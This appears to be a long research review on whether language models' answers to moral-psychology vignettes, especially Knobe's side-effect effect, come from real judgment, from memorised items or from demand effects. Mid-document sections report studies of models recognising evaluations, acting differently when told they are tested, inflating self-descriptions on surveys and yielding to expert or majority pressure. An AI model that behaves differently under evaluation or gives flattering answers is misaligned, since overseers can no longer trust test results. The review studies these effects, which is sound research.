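| Llama 3.1 70b | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

After rewording, GPT-4o-mini's ratings moved about a fifth as far as people's did, and Llama's and Centaur's moved a little over half as far. Centaur's extra training on people's answers in psychology experiments made almost no difference. The correlation between original and reworded ratings differed reliably from the human correlation for the two GPT models, but not for Llama or Centaur. In a separate test, however, rewording did affect Llama and Centaur differently from people.

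The near-perfect correlations on the original items are also weak evidence on this question. People's average ratings for those 30 acts are all below −1.9 or above 2.3, so a program that rated every good act +1 and every bad act −1 would also correlate with people at 0.99.

### Why a model might miss the change

Schröder and colleagues argue that we should expect a model trained on sequences of tokens to treat similar sequences alike, whatever they mean. Most of the words in "a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners" also appear in approving accounts of campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. If the model's rating depends mainly on those shared words, replacing "wrongfully" with "rightfully" will barely change it, whereas a person who pictures the campaign sees at once that it would free guilty people.

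The model may rely on surface wording in this way because it recalls the original item, and the reworded sentence is similar enough to bring back the original's rating. It could equally be using crude word associations learned from many texts, which wouldn't require the test items to have been in its training data. The experiment can't separate these explanations because all the originals came from published studies. Researchers could test them by writing new pairs of sentences that differ in the same way. If a model overlooks the change there too, memory of the originals can't be the reason.

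The result could also have other causes. A model may treat "shave" as a misprint for "shame", which is often the right thing for an assistant to do. The instructions told both people and models that strange words were not errors, but that warning may have had little effect on the models. The models' prompt also included example scenarios with ratings, and if those described ordinary good and bad deeds, they may have led the models to read the odd scenarios as ordinary too.

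GPT-4o-mini seems to have taken the change in the wedding example into account. Its rating rose, perhaps because missing your own wedding is a greater sacrifice. People may also have missed some edits. They still gave a positive average rating to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, and their ratings varied far more than for the original, so some of them probably read "into" as "across".

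GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and GPT-3.5 is even older, so the strongest models of late 2026 may not make the same mistakes. The method is still useful, especially alongside edits that should not change the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) made such edits to posts from "Am I the Asshole?", removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail or switching the narrator. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all kept the original conflict. Researchers need both tests because a model that gives the same verdict in every case would pass this one and fail the one with cats and rats.

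### New stories with the same structure

Another check is to write new stories that keep the structure of the published ones. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) did this for judgements about rule-breaking in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*. In one published story, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent disturbances. A well-trained guide dog breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, while an unruly pet monkey does the reverse. In the new version, the animals are a service dog and a squawking parrot.

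In this study, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90b) rated either the published or the new stories. The models' training data ended by May 2024, before the new stories went online. In both sets, the wording and the purpose each affected people's ratings and every model's ratings.

This means that recall of the exact sentences can't be the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence against recall of the finding, because a model could recognise the puzzle despite the new wording. The new stories follow the old ones closely, and another of the rules bans vehicles from a park, an example that legal philosophers have debated for decades.

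Nunes and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models' answers correlated more strongly with people's on the new stories than on the published ones. If the models were recalling the published stories, we would expect the reverse, but by then the new stories were online too.

Models can also do worse on new stories for reasons other than contamination. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had 590 people compare moral analyses by six models with analyses by ordinary people. On 12 published vignettes, no model did reliably worse than people on any of five measures, such as picking out the morally relevant features. On 12 new scenarios, several models did significantly worse than people at picking out those features. Contamination could explain that drop, but so could the irrelevant details that the new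 scenarios mixed in with the relevant facts. A clean test would add the same kind of details to the published vignettes.

Rewording a famous case doesn't guarantee that it will be new to a model. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reworded a published scenario that tempts a model to trade on inside information. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B did not trade on the information in any of the 27,000 reworded trials. The models may be firmly disposed against insider trading, or their training may have taught them to recognise and refuse this particular scenario, so the researchers wrote new scenarios for their main study.

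In the trolley problem, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person to save several. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) disguised it as a "trolley in the skies". The small model Zephyr 7B favoured intervening in 16.2% of its answers to the classic version and 84.3% to the disguised one. The famous wording may have triggered a stored answer. But Zephyr also chose to divert the classic trolley 63.2% of the time while usually answering that this was not permissible, so its answers were inconsistent even without the disguise.

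### Findings the model could not have read

Even when a test uses a new story, a model may recall the earlier finding that the story is meant to test. To rule this out, researchers need to test for an effect that was not yet public when the model's training data ended. *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* set this as an ideal in 2023 but noted that it is hard to enforce when someone else has trained the model on an enormous body of text.

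The largest test of this kind covers social science in general. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 overall and at 0.90 for unpublished studies. The later version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations were again high for studies that were not public by the end of GPT-4's training data, though the predicted effects were systematically too large.

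So GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative size of a study's effects without having read the study. However, an unpublished experiment may still test a familiar idea. GPT-4 was also asked to simulate other people's answers, which a system could do well without making moral judgements of its own.

Nunes and colleagues found something similar for rule-breaking. People gave slightly less weight to a rule's wording in the new stories than in the published ones. Breaking the wording raised their ratings by 2.78 points in the new stories and 3.08 in the published ones, on a seven-point scale. Nobody had predicted this difference, so no model could have read about it, yet all four models also gave less weight to the wording in the new stories. This is better evidence of generalisation than the main result, but it depends on a small human difference (p = 0.036), and the models' results are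 not independent because all four were trained on much the same text.

### A published result that models should not reproduce

A cleverer test uses an earlier experiment in which people who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on a rule's wording, while those who had to answer within four seconds relied more on its purpose. A model that answers with a single token does the same amount of computation whether it is told to wait or to answer quickly. Nunes and colleagues reasoned that a model repeating the published result should still show the human pattern, while one that judged the cases for itself should respond the same way under either instruction.

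GPT-4o and Llama ignored instructions to wait or hurry, while Gemini and Claude partly followed the human pattern. When an act broke only the wording of a rule, Claude called it a violation 98% of the time when told to wait and 89% of the time when told to hurry. Gemini did so 70% and 54% of the time. But when an act defeated only the rule's purpose, Gemini's answers hardly changed and Claude's moved in the opposite direction from people's. None of the four models reproduced the whole published result, which counts against simple recall of it. The partial match in Gemini and Claude might come from memory, or from imitating how a hurried person would answer.

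### Can the model complete the original text?

The most direct way to test a model's recall of a vignette is to give it the first half and see whether it continues word for word, for example by stopping the chairman story just before the chairman replies. Published tests of this kind are hard to find for moral vignettes, but work on other material shows that they need a control.

*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) used a multiple-choice version on descriptions of places. GPT-6 Luna saw four variants of each text and had to identify the one that appeared word for word in a public dataset. It favoured the right one 47.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But it also favoured the unaltered text 47.2% of the time when the descriptions had never been published, so it was picking the more natural wording rather than remembering the text. For the chairman story, the control would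 be a new story in Knobe's style, with altered versions made in the same way.

Even with a control, the check covers only exact wording. A model may have learned Knobe's finding without being able to recite the chairman story. And even if it can recite the story, it may still answer the question by working out what the chairman knew and wanted, as a philosopher who knows the story by heart can.

### What new items cannot exclude

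A model that passes a test with new items can't be recalling those items, but this holds only while they stay new. The model could still be relying on statistical learning from other texts. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes memory spread across many related texts, which persists when items are paraphrased and can be detected only with genuinely novel material. There is no sharp boundary between that kind of memory and a general regularity. For example, a model that has read thousands of arguments about careless drivers has seen most of what it needs to judge a new story about a careless cyclist.

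People also learn moral judgments partly from other people's language. Children learn what to condemn partly from how adults talk, and adults draw on gossip, fiction and the news. Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, note renewed interest in the idea that statistical learning from language underlies a broad range of human cognition. So the fact that a model learned from other people's verdicts doesn't rule out moral processing like a person's. Recalling a published answer would rule it out, at least for that story, because Knobe's participants had no published answer to recall.

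## Do models give the answer the experiment seems to want?

A model that has never seen Knobe's experiment could still reproduce his result through a demand effect, by guessing what the researcher hopes to find. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) uses the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey a study's hypothesis to human participants, from campus rumours to the procedure itself. Orne argued that participants want the study to succeed, so they look for its purpose and, often without realising it, act in ways that support the hypothesis.

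One of Orne's experiments left people alone for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, water and a sandwich. Half of them had a red panic button, like those used in sensory deprivation studies. The other half had no button and believed they were a control group. The two groups differed on 13 of 14 measures in the direction expected from real sensory deprivation. Orne also suspected that very obvious cues can have the opposite effect, because people who see what the researcher wants may respond the other way in an effort to be honest.

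Later work on surveys found much weaker demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published designs with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. About a third of those who weren't told could pick the hypothesis from a list afterwards. Telling people the hypothesis raised that share but didn't make the experiments' effects larger. Even when the researchers told two groups opposite hypotheses, neither group's answers shifted toward the hypothesis it was given. Only a 25-cent bonus for confirming the hypothesis sometimes made a difference, and only on one of the two survey platforms. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, changed what participants thought the researcher wanted in 11 classic tasks and put the typical limit on demand effects at 0.13 standard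 deviations.

To produce a demand effect, a participant has to recognise the study, work out the expected result, and act on it. Many people don't work out the expected result because they see only one version of a story or aren't paying attention. A fine-tuned model may do all three more easily, since its training data includes books on experimental method and its developers rewarded answers that people liked.

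### Recognising a test and acting on it

Models are moderately good at the first step, recognising a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best model scored 0.714 and people scored 0.819, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But many models were mostly recognising a format. When the researchers used prompts whose format no longer indicated whether they were tests, the highest score fell to 0.622 and several models that had done well dropped to chance. This matters less for moral vignettes, because their format usually does show that they are part of a study.

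Asking many questions in one conversation makes it even easier for a model to detect a study. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a sceptical character played by a model asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework", and grew more suspicious as the questions continued. Most researchers give each vignette its own conversation, which removes this cue.

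It is less clear whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But in *Value Leakage* (2026), adding a note that the task was an evaluation greatly reduced the bias that models' own values introduced into their answers. The findings may differ because a researcher's explicit statement affects a model differently from the model's own passing remark.

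Even when a prompt states whether the situation is a test or real, the effect is hard to interpret. Nayan and colleagues added one of several sentences to harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied. Compliance fell by an average of 4.8 percentage points when the sentence said that a grader would assess the response, and by 5.8 when it said that the situation was real. If the models had been behaving well only for the grader, these two sentences should have had opposite effects. Both sentences may simply have signalled that the answer mattered.

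The middle step, working out the expected result, has received the least attention, and asking a model about it can distort the answer. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) found that models told to state whether they were in a test treated the instruction as evidence that they were. Orne had the same difficulty when he interviewed participants, whose answers also depended on what he seemed to want to hear.

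### Answering to look good

A model may choose answers that make it look good, even without knowing the hypothesis. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes. When shown five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell that they came from a personality survey more than 90% of the time. As the batch grew from one question to 20, GPT-4 described itself as more agreeable, conscientious, outgoing and open, and less neurotic, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect as showing it five questions. Reversing the wording of the items roughly halved the shift, so a habit of agreeing may explain some of it.

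*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) found a similar pattern with four models from 2024 and four health questionnaires. In 14 of 16 combinations, the models reported better health or habits when all the items appeared together. GPT-4o mini's anxiety score, for example, fell from 15.8 to 7.7 out of 21, though the model also reported more drinking. O'Malley points out that a longer prompt can change answers in other ways, such as by making their style more clinical, so the shift doesn't prove that the models guessed they were being assessed.

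Newer models can present themselves favourably when told to. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, play people with set personalities and answer either honestly or to make a good impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to make a good impression reliably shifted answers in all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the models instead had to choose between two equally desirable statements, only four of the 45 shifts were reliable. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment measures their ability to present themselves favourably and leaves open how often they do so unprompted.

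Mummolo and Peterson treat social desirability and demand as separate problems, because the flattering answer may not be the one the researcher predicts. In the chairman story, the flattering answer is probably also the predicted one. A model that gives the flattering answer would condemn the chairman for harming the environment and give him no credit for helping it, because he didn't care about either effect. The first response raises P(yes | harm) and the second lowers P(yes | help), so both increase E, and subtracting one probability from the other doesn't remove the problem.

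A researcher could adapt Okada and colleagues' method and ask the model to choose between "he harmed the environment intentionally" and "he knowingly harmed the environment, but not intentionally". Both statements criticise the chairman, so a tendency to criticise him would be less likely to explain why a model picked the first.

### What happens when the prompt names the study

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested directly whether models need to know which experiment they are in. The benchmark, PsyAgentBench, adapts classic psychology experiments and varies three features of each:

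- The prompt either names the study or presents the same task as routine work.
- The task uses either the textbook material or invented material with the same structure.
- The model gets no persona, an agreeable one ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") or a sceptical one that is comfortable disagreeing.

In the best-known of these experiments, Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Bose wrote the other answers into a shared transcript before the model replied. The invented version used strings of symbols instead of lines.

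The table shows results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, run without a persona. The last row shows refusals because they were that experiment's main finding.

| Measure | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: share of answers that follow the wrong majority | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Anchoring: how far estimates move towards a number in the prompt (1 = all the way) | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
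| Framing: extra preference for the safe option when outcomes are described as gains | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | about 0.50 |
| Sunk cost: extra willingness to continue a project after investing in it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 0.35 |
| Group favouritism: refusals to divide points between groups | 14.4% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 10.0% | – |

Conformity appeared only when the prompt named the study. In conforming replies, the model gave the correct answer and then overrode it to follow the group, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. It also conformed more than twice as often as people, whose published rate is about 37%. This looks more like acting out what the experiment is famous for than reproducing the published rate.

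Without a persona, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B conformed less than 1% of the time in every condition. But when the prompt used the agreeable persona and named the study, the 70B model conformed 46.2% of the time on the textbook task and 3.8% on the invented one. Recall of the textbook experiment would produce a steep drop like this, though the invented task was also harder for the Llama models. With the same persona, gpt-oss-120B dropped only from 96.7% to 85.8%, so its conformity depended less on familiar material. The sceptical persona eliminated conformity in all three models.

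The framing effect also depended on the name, but it was larger on invented material, which is evidence against the model recalling the exact textbook result. The model may instead have learned the general pattern that such studies find and reproduced that pattern when told it was in one. With the sceptical persona, the named effect reversed, to −0.32 on the textbook scenario and −0.46 on the invented one.

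Naming the study made almost no difference to anchoring, which depended on whether the model could already answer the question. The model ignored the suggested number for real quantities and adopted it for invented ones, where it had no other information, so this may be sensible use of evidence rather than a bias. The model never showed a sunk cost effect, but the stories described poor prospects for continuing, and it consistently acted on that information.

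In the favouritism experiment, naming the study made refusals more common when groups were based on a preference for one of two painters, but less common when they were assigned by a coin flip. Either persona sharply reduced refusals. Each condition therefore lost a different set of answers to refusals, so the remaining answers are hard to compare. The same problem could easily affect moral vignettes about violence or abuse.

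Bose collected 41,904 trials, some of them from two experiments that failed. In one, about returning a favour, the agreeable persona always complied with a request and the sceptical one almost never did, whether or not there had been a favour, so the responses reflected the persona rather than the favour. In the other, the model estimated how many respondents shared its preference, but the respondents were repeated runs of the same model, so they agreed with one another far more than people would.

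These results are strong evidence that a study's name can create an effect in gpt-oss-120B, but much weaker evidence about models in general, because only the conformity experiment used more than one model and each kind of material came from a single scenario. Most of the experiments also weren't about morality, though dividing points between groups raises a question of fairness.

The name may also have worked as an instruction. "Asch conformity experiment" contains the word "conformity", so a model could conform without knowing anything about Asch. Bose proposes testing this by wrongly telling a model in the line task that it is in an anchoring study and seeing whether it stops conforming. That test has not been run, nor has one in which the prompt leaves out the name but makes the experiment easy to recognise.

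### Yielding to other people's moral opinions

A prompt can also state the wanted answer outright. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then added that experts or a majority favoured one of them. These nudges gave no reasons. Some pointed towards the answer that the benchmark counted as correct and others away from it. Across 972,000 responses to such prompts, they compared two rates:

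A = (share of wrong first answers corrected after a helpful nudge) / (share of right first answers abandoned after a misleading nudge)

A model that can tell good advice from bad should have an A above 1. With strongly worded nudges, the average A was 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. On the moral questions, models gave up about 37% of their answers in either direction. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased both kinds of change, while telling the models to judge independently reduced both by about the same amount. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models yield to moral pressure whether or not it improves their answers.

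That conclusion goes too far, because the models' first answers to the moral questions matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. Both rates count how often a model abandons its first answer. If those answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, the model can't tell which ones the benchmark counts as right, so it should abandon right and wrong answers equally often and A should be close to 1. Kim and Flanigan found that misleading nudges still changed moral answers more often than factual ones when they counted only confident answers, or only questions on which most models agreed. But neither check shows that the models' moral answers are related to the benchmark's. The low scores are odd for a benchmark that includes everyday questions of right and wrong, and may come from the two-answer format.

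Under misleading pressure, GPT-4o abandoned 13.1% of its correct moral answers and GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2%, so a hint that barely affects one model could determine another's result. The pressure came from citing experts or a majority rather than the user's own view. Models also tend to agree with what a user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy, and a user's moral opinion could change more or fewer answers than this pressure did.

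### The same design for the side-effect asymmetry

Studies that compare named and unnamed conditions using moral vignettes are hard to find. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026), which has one of the closest designs, put moral questions to four systems, including gpt-oss-120B and Llama 3.3 70B, with and without announcing that an evaluation of moral depth was under way. The announcement reveals that the model is being tested, but not which answer the researcher expects.

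A test of the side-effect asymmetry could use the chairman story and several new stories with the same structure, in four conditions. The first would mention no study and put the story in an ordinary request, such as one for help with a news report. The second would name Knobe's experiment without giving its result. The third would include a statement that researchers expect people to call the harm intentional more often than the help, and the fourth would include the opposite statement. Knobe's surname gives no clue to the answer, unlike the word "conformity". Replacing it with a made-up surname would show whether merely mentioning a study changes the model's answers.

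The table gives invented values of E for the new stories.

| How the model answers | No study mentioned | Knobe named | True result stated | Opposite result stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It judges the story itself | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| It recalls Knobe's finding when reminded | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| It gives the answer the researcher expects | 0.10 | 0.80 if it knows the finding, otherwise 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.80 |

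Only the last column separates recall from demand, and Bose's design has no equivalent. It is also the only useful column for a model like GPT-4, whose E is already 1.00 on the original story, so a hint can't increase it.

Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose E is 0.60 when the prompt mentions no study, 0.75 when it states the true result and 0.35 when it states the opposite result. Stated expectations would then change the asymmetry by 0.40, but demand could not explain the whole effect, because an asymmetry of 0.35 would remain even when the prompt stated the opposite result. Memory of Knobe's finding might still explain why it remained. People should also answer in all four conditions, because Mummolo and Peterson's results suggest that E would hardly change for people.

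The hints could still act as instructions. A researcher could check this by adding them to stories about clearly deliberate or accidental acts. If a model calls an obvious accident intentional when told that researchers expect that answer, it is following the prompt, regardless of how it interprets the story.

Orne's method would help with the middle step, working out the expected result. He described an experiment to people who had not taken part and asked them what it was meant to show. Those people could not then serve as participants, but a model can answer this question and respond to the vignette in separate conversations, with nothing carried over between them. If a model shows the asymmetry but can't predict it when shown both versions of the story, demand is an unlikely explanation.

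## Can a text-trained model test linguistic explanations of human moral effects?

If a model shows the side-effect asymmetry without inferring what the researcher wants, the result might help explain why people show it. One long-standing explanation is that the asymmetry comes from how people use the word "intentionally" in conversation. Language models learned to use that word from text, so they seem like a natural way to test this explanation.

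### Implied innocence or a moral concept?

Adams and Steadman (2004) offered a pragmatic explanation, based on what an answer would imply in conversation. If you say that someone didn't break a vase intentionally, listeners will usually take you to mean that the person isn't to blame. Participants who blame the chairman for harming the environment may therefore avoid saying that he didn't do it intentionally, even if they believe he didn't. They can deny that the chairman who helps the environment did so intentionally without implying anything misleading, because he deserves no credit for something he didn't care about. On this account, the asymmetry shows how people talk about blame, and their concept of intentional action may not involve moral judgment at all.

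Knobe holds that moral evaluation is part of the concept of intentional action. In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations* (2004), he tested this by asking about intentional action without using the word "intentionally". People normally use "in order to" only for things done intentionally, so it sounds wrong to say that someone tripped in order to get a beer. Knobe gave each of 77 people one version of the chairman story and asked how it sounded to say that the chairman harmed (or helped) the environment in order to increase profits. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average was +0.6 for harm and −1 for help.

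So the asymmetry remains without the word "intentionally". But participants who want to condemn the chairman can still do so by accepting the sentence about harm, so their answers may still reflect that wish.

Other researchers call the asymmetry a bias. On this view, people have a morally neutral concept of intentional action, but their reaction to the chairman distorts how they apply it. In *Person as scientist, person as moralist* (2010), Knobe groups this view with the pragmatic one because, on both views, something outside the concept interferes with people's answers. *The Psychologist*, a British psychology magazine, reports that people with damage to a brain region crucial for emotional responses still show the effect. That counts against a bias driven by emotion, though a bias needn't involve strong feelings.

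### The asymmetry with other verbs

Pettit and Knobe's *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment* (2009) presents evidence that the asymmetry remains when the question uses a different verb, which suggests that it doesn't come from a peculiarity of the word "intentionally". The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement about the agent | Bad outcome | Good outcome | Difference |
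|---|---|---|---|
| Had a desire to bring it about | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Decided to bring it about | 4.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Advocated it | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Was in favour of it | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Was opposed to it | 2.3 | 3.4 | −1.1 |

The figures for desire and decision come from the chairman story. In the story for "advocated" and "in favour of", an assistant manager argues for a more profitable way of making coffee that will give employees either more work or less. In the story for "opposed", a chief executive rejects a policy only because it would reduce profits. The policy would also have either harmed or helped the environment.

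The difference appears even with the noun "intention". In Knobe's 2004 experiments, 29% of people said that it was the chairman's intention to harm the environment, while nobody said that it was his intention to help it. The sample was tiny, since the published percentages imply about five of 17 people in the harm case and none of 16 in the help case.

Pettit and Knobe explain the pattern by comparing it to temperature. Coffee at room temperature seems cold and beer at room temperature seems warm, because we expect coffee to be hotter. In the same way, people may compare the chairman's attitude with the attitude he ought to have. Let a be his attitude towards the outcome, from strongly against (negative) to strongly in favour (positive), and let d be the attitude that people expect of him. A word such as "intentionally" applies if:

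a − d > k

where k is how favourable an attitude the word requires. The chairman doesn't care either way, so a = 0. If people expect him to oppose harm (d = −1) and welcome help (d = +1), then a − d is +1 for harm and −1 for help. With k = 0, only the harm counts as intentional. "Desire" might need k = 2, which neither case reaches, but the harm comes closer and gets higher ratings. "Opposed" requires a negative value of a − d, so its ratings go the other way.

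Pettit and Knobe predicted that someone would eventually refute this hypothesis, and one of their own experiments already produced a result it doesn't cover. A man who doesn't know the code for a bomb presses keys at random, hoping to detonate it in one version and to defuse it in the other, with a one in ten million chance of success. People agreed more that he "intended" to detonate the bomb (5.6) than that he "intended" to defuse it (3.8), though they agreed equally that he wanted to do so. The outcome is his goal in both versions, so the hypothesis about attitudes doesn't predict the difference.

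These results rule out explanations that apply only to "intentionally", which were the study's main target. They are compatible with a broader pragmatic account, because in every row of the table the answers people favour are also the more critical ones. Refusing to say that the chief executive was "opposed to harming the environment", for example, avoids flattering him. Pettit and Knobe also asked whether the executive deserved blame and found no significant difference between the two versions. But the averages were 3.6 and 2.7, a gap nearly as large as the one for "opposed", and a sample of 56 students was too small to show that blame played no part.

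### Giving people another way to condemn the chairman

Speakers can cancel an implication by adding a few words, as in "she didn't break it intentionally, but she's still to blame". If the pragmatic account is right, people should stop calling the harm intentional once they can condemn the chairman in some other way.

Lindauer and Southwood (2021), in *How to cancel the Knobe effect*, reported exactly this. Participants rated a statement that the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally, but harmed it knowingly and deserved blame. They agreed about as much as other participants agreed that the helpful chairman didn't help intentionally, so the asymmetry seemed to disappear.

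However, participants may have accepted the statement despite disagreeing with its first half, because it was their only chance to condemn the chairman. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, tested this by having 67 people rank four statements covering every combination of intention and blame. About 52% put "he did it intentionally and is to blame" first. Only 21% put "he didn't do it intentionally but is to blame" first, although it condemns the chairman just as strongly. In another of their studies, 54 people rated whether the chairman deserved blame before rating whether he had acted intentionally. They still tended to say that he had, and none of them said that he was to blame but hadn't acted intentionally.

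One remaining puzzle is that half of the 50 people who rated all four statements agreed both that he did it intentionally and is to blame, and that he didn't do it intentionally but is to blame. Sytsma and colleagues suggest that "intentionally" may have a wide sense, close to "knowingly", and a narrow one, close to "on purpose", and that the word "but" draws attention to the narrow one. If so, part of the asymmetry could depend on which sense each story brings to mind, a linguistic explanation that doesn't involve avoiding implications. Still, the simple pragmatic account predicted the wrong answers in all three studies.

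### Autistic and non-autistic participants

Autistic people tend to have more difficulty with social communication, so some researchers would expect an effect that depends on conversational implications to be weaker in them. In *Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non-Autistic Individuals*, Hernández-Conde and Vicente (2025) gave 99 autistic and 99 non-autistic adults the chairman story and two new ones. In one, a candidate uses a campaign argument that will also give voters a right or wrong idea of the economy. In the other, a mayor modernises the street furniture, which will also make the city prettier or uglier.

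E is again the size of the asymmetry. The last column shows how many people disagreed that the agent had done the right thing when the side effect was bad.

| Side effect | Participants | Bad: intentional | Good: intentional | E | Disapproved of the bad decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Autistic | 92% | 13% | 0.79 | 91% |
| Environment | Non-autistic | 82% | 12% | 0.70 | 94% |
| Voters' beliefs | Autistic | 87% | 53% | 0.34 | 62% |
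| Voters' beliefs | Non-autistic | 74% | 26% | 0.48 | 83% |
| City's appearance | Autistic | 85% | 31% | 0.54 | 27% |
| City's appearance | Non-autistic | 65% | 34% | 0.31 | 52% |

On the chairman story, the asymmetry was at least as strong in autistic participants as in the comparison group. This is only indirect evidence against the pragmatic account, because the study didn't measure whether anyone noticed the implication about blame. The groups also differed in other ways. The autistic participants were native English speakers who were recruited online and paid, while the others were mostly Spanish-speaking students and professors who read the stories in English.

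The mayor's story is stronger evidence against the pragmatic account. Among autistic participants, 85% said he had made the city uglier intentionally, but only 27% disapproved of his decision. So at least 58% called the side effect intentional without condemning the decision, and a wish to condemn it can't explain their answers. But they might have approved of the new furniture overall and still blamed him for the ugliness, so a better question would have asked about blame for the side effect alone.

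### The argument from a learner that has only text

None of these human experiments can show what a learner would pick up from language alone, because every participant has also been blamed, felt anger and watched other people act. A language model seems to offer that missing case. The argument has three steps:

1. A model learned only from text.
2. It shows the side-effect asymmetry on new stories.
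3. Therefore text is enough to produce the asymmetry in at least one kind of learner.

Linguists have long used arguments of this form. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes an early case from 1997, when Landauer and Dumais used a program that learned word meanings from the passages in which words appear. They called it an existence proof that a general statistical learner could acquire vocabulary about as fast as a child, and used it to argue against theories that give inborn knowledge a large role. *Using AI to replicate human experimental results* (2025) reports that a model largely matched people's responses to verbs of motion, and similarly concludes that the information behind those responses must be available in language.

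The argument's conclusion is modest. It would refute anyone who claims that no learner could acquire the asymmetry without emotions, an inborn moral sense or the experience of being blamed. It wouldn't decide between Knobe and Adams and Steadman. If writers avoid "not intentionally" because it sounds like an excuse, their text will contain the asymmetry. If their concept of intentional action is moral, their text will contain it too, and a model trained to predict that text should learn it in either case:

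P(model shows the effect | pragmatic account) ≈ P(model shows the effect | conceptual account)

A result that is about equally likely on both accounts can't favour either. The asymmetry could be learnable from language without being a by-product of conversation, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

### Did the model learn only from text?

Chatbots don't satisfy the first step, because their developers also trained them on people's preferences between answers. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), which tested whether a model could track characters' beliefs, excluded models trained on human feedback for this reason. Such training matters even more for the side-effect asymmetry, because if people prefer answers that condemn harm, fine-tuning could teach a model to avoid seeming to excuse the chairman. That would closely resemble the pressure that Adams and Steadman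 describe in people.

The evidence so far doesn't support the first two steps in the same model. The models in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* showed a clear asymmetry only after fine-tuning. The weak asymmetry in the base models may reflect trouble with the rating scale. The sufficiency argument lacks a clear example until a base model shows the asymmetry in a format that suits it.

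Older research on word statistics avoids the problem of human feedback, but it supports a weaker claim. In the 1950s, according to Millière, the psychologist Charles Osgood had people rate concepts on many scales and found that good versus bad was one of three main dimensions. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) then found evaluations in text itself. They used word vectors, lists of numbers that a program computes from the words that tend to appear near each word, and scored each word w by:

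s(w) = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

Flowers scored higher than insects, and musical instruments higher than weapons. The vectors also reproduced human prejudices about race and gender. Schramowski and colleagues (2022) studied phrases about actions instead of single words. They found a direction in the internal representations of BERT, an early language model, that orders actions roughly as people rank them from wrong to right.

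These studies show that text carries information about what people consider good and bad, but they don't show the side-effect asymmetry itself. The asymmetry depends on combining how bad an outcome is with what the agent knew and wanted, and a vector for "harm" is the same whether or not the chairman knew about the damage.

### Whose effect is in the text?

The people who wrote the training text already had the asymmetry. This doesn't refute the sufficiency argument, because their text may still be all a learner needs to acquire the asymmetry. But even if a model learned it from that text, we still wouldn't know why the writers have it. At most, the model would show how the asymmetry could pass from one generation to the next.

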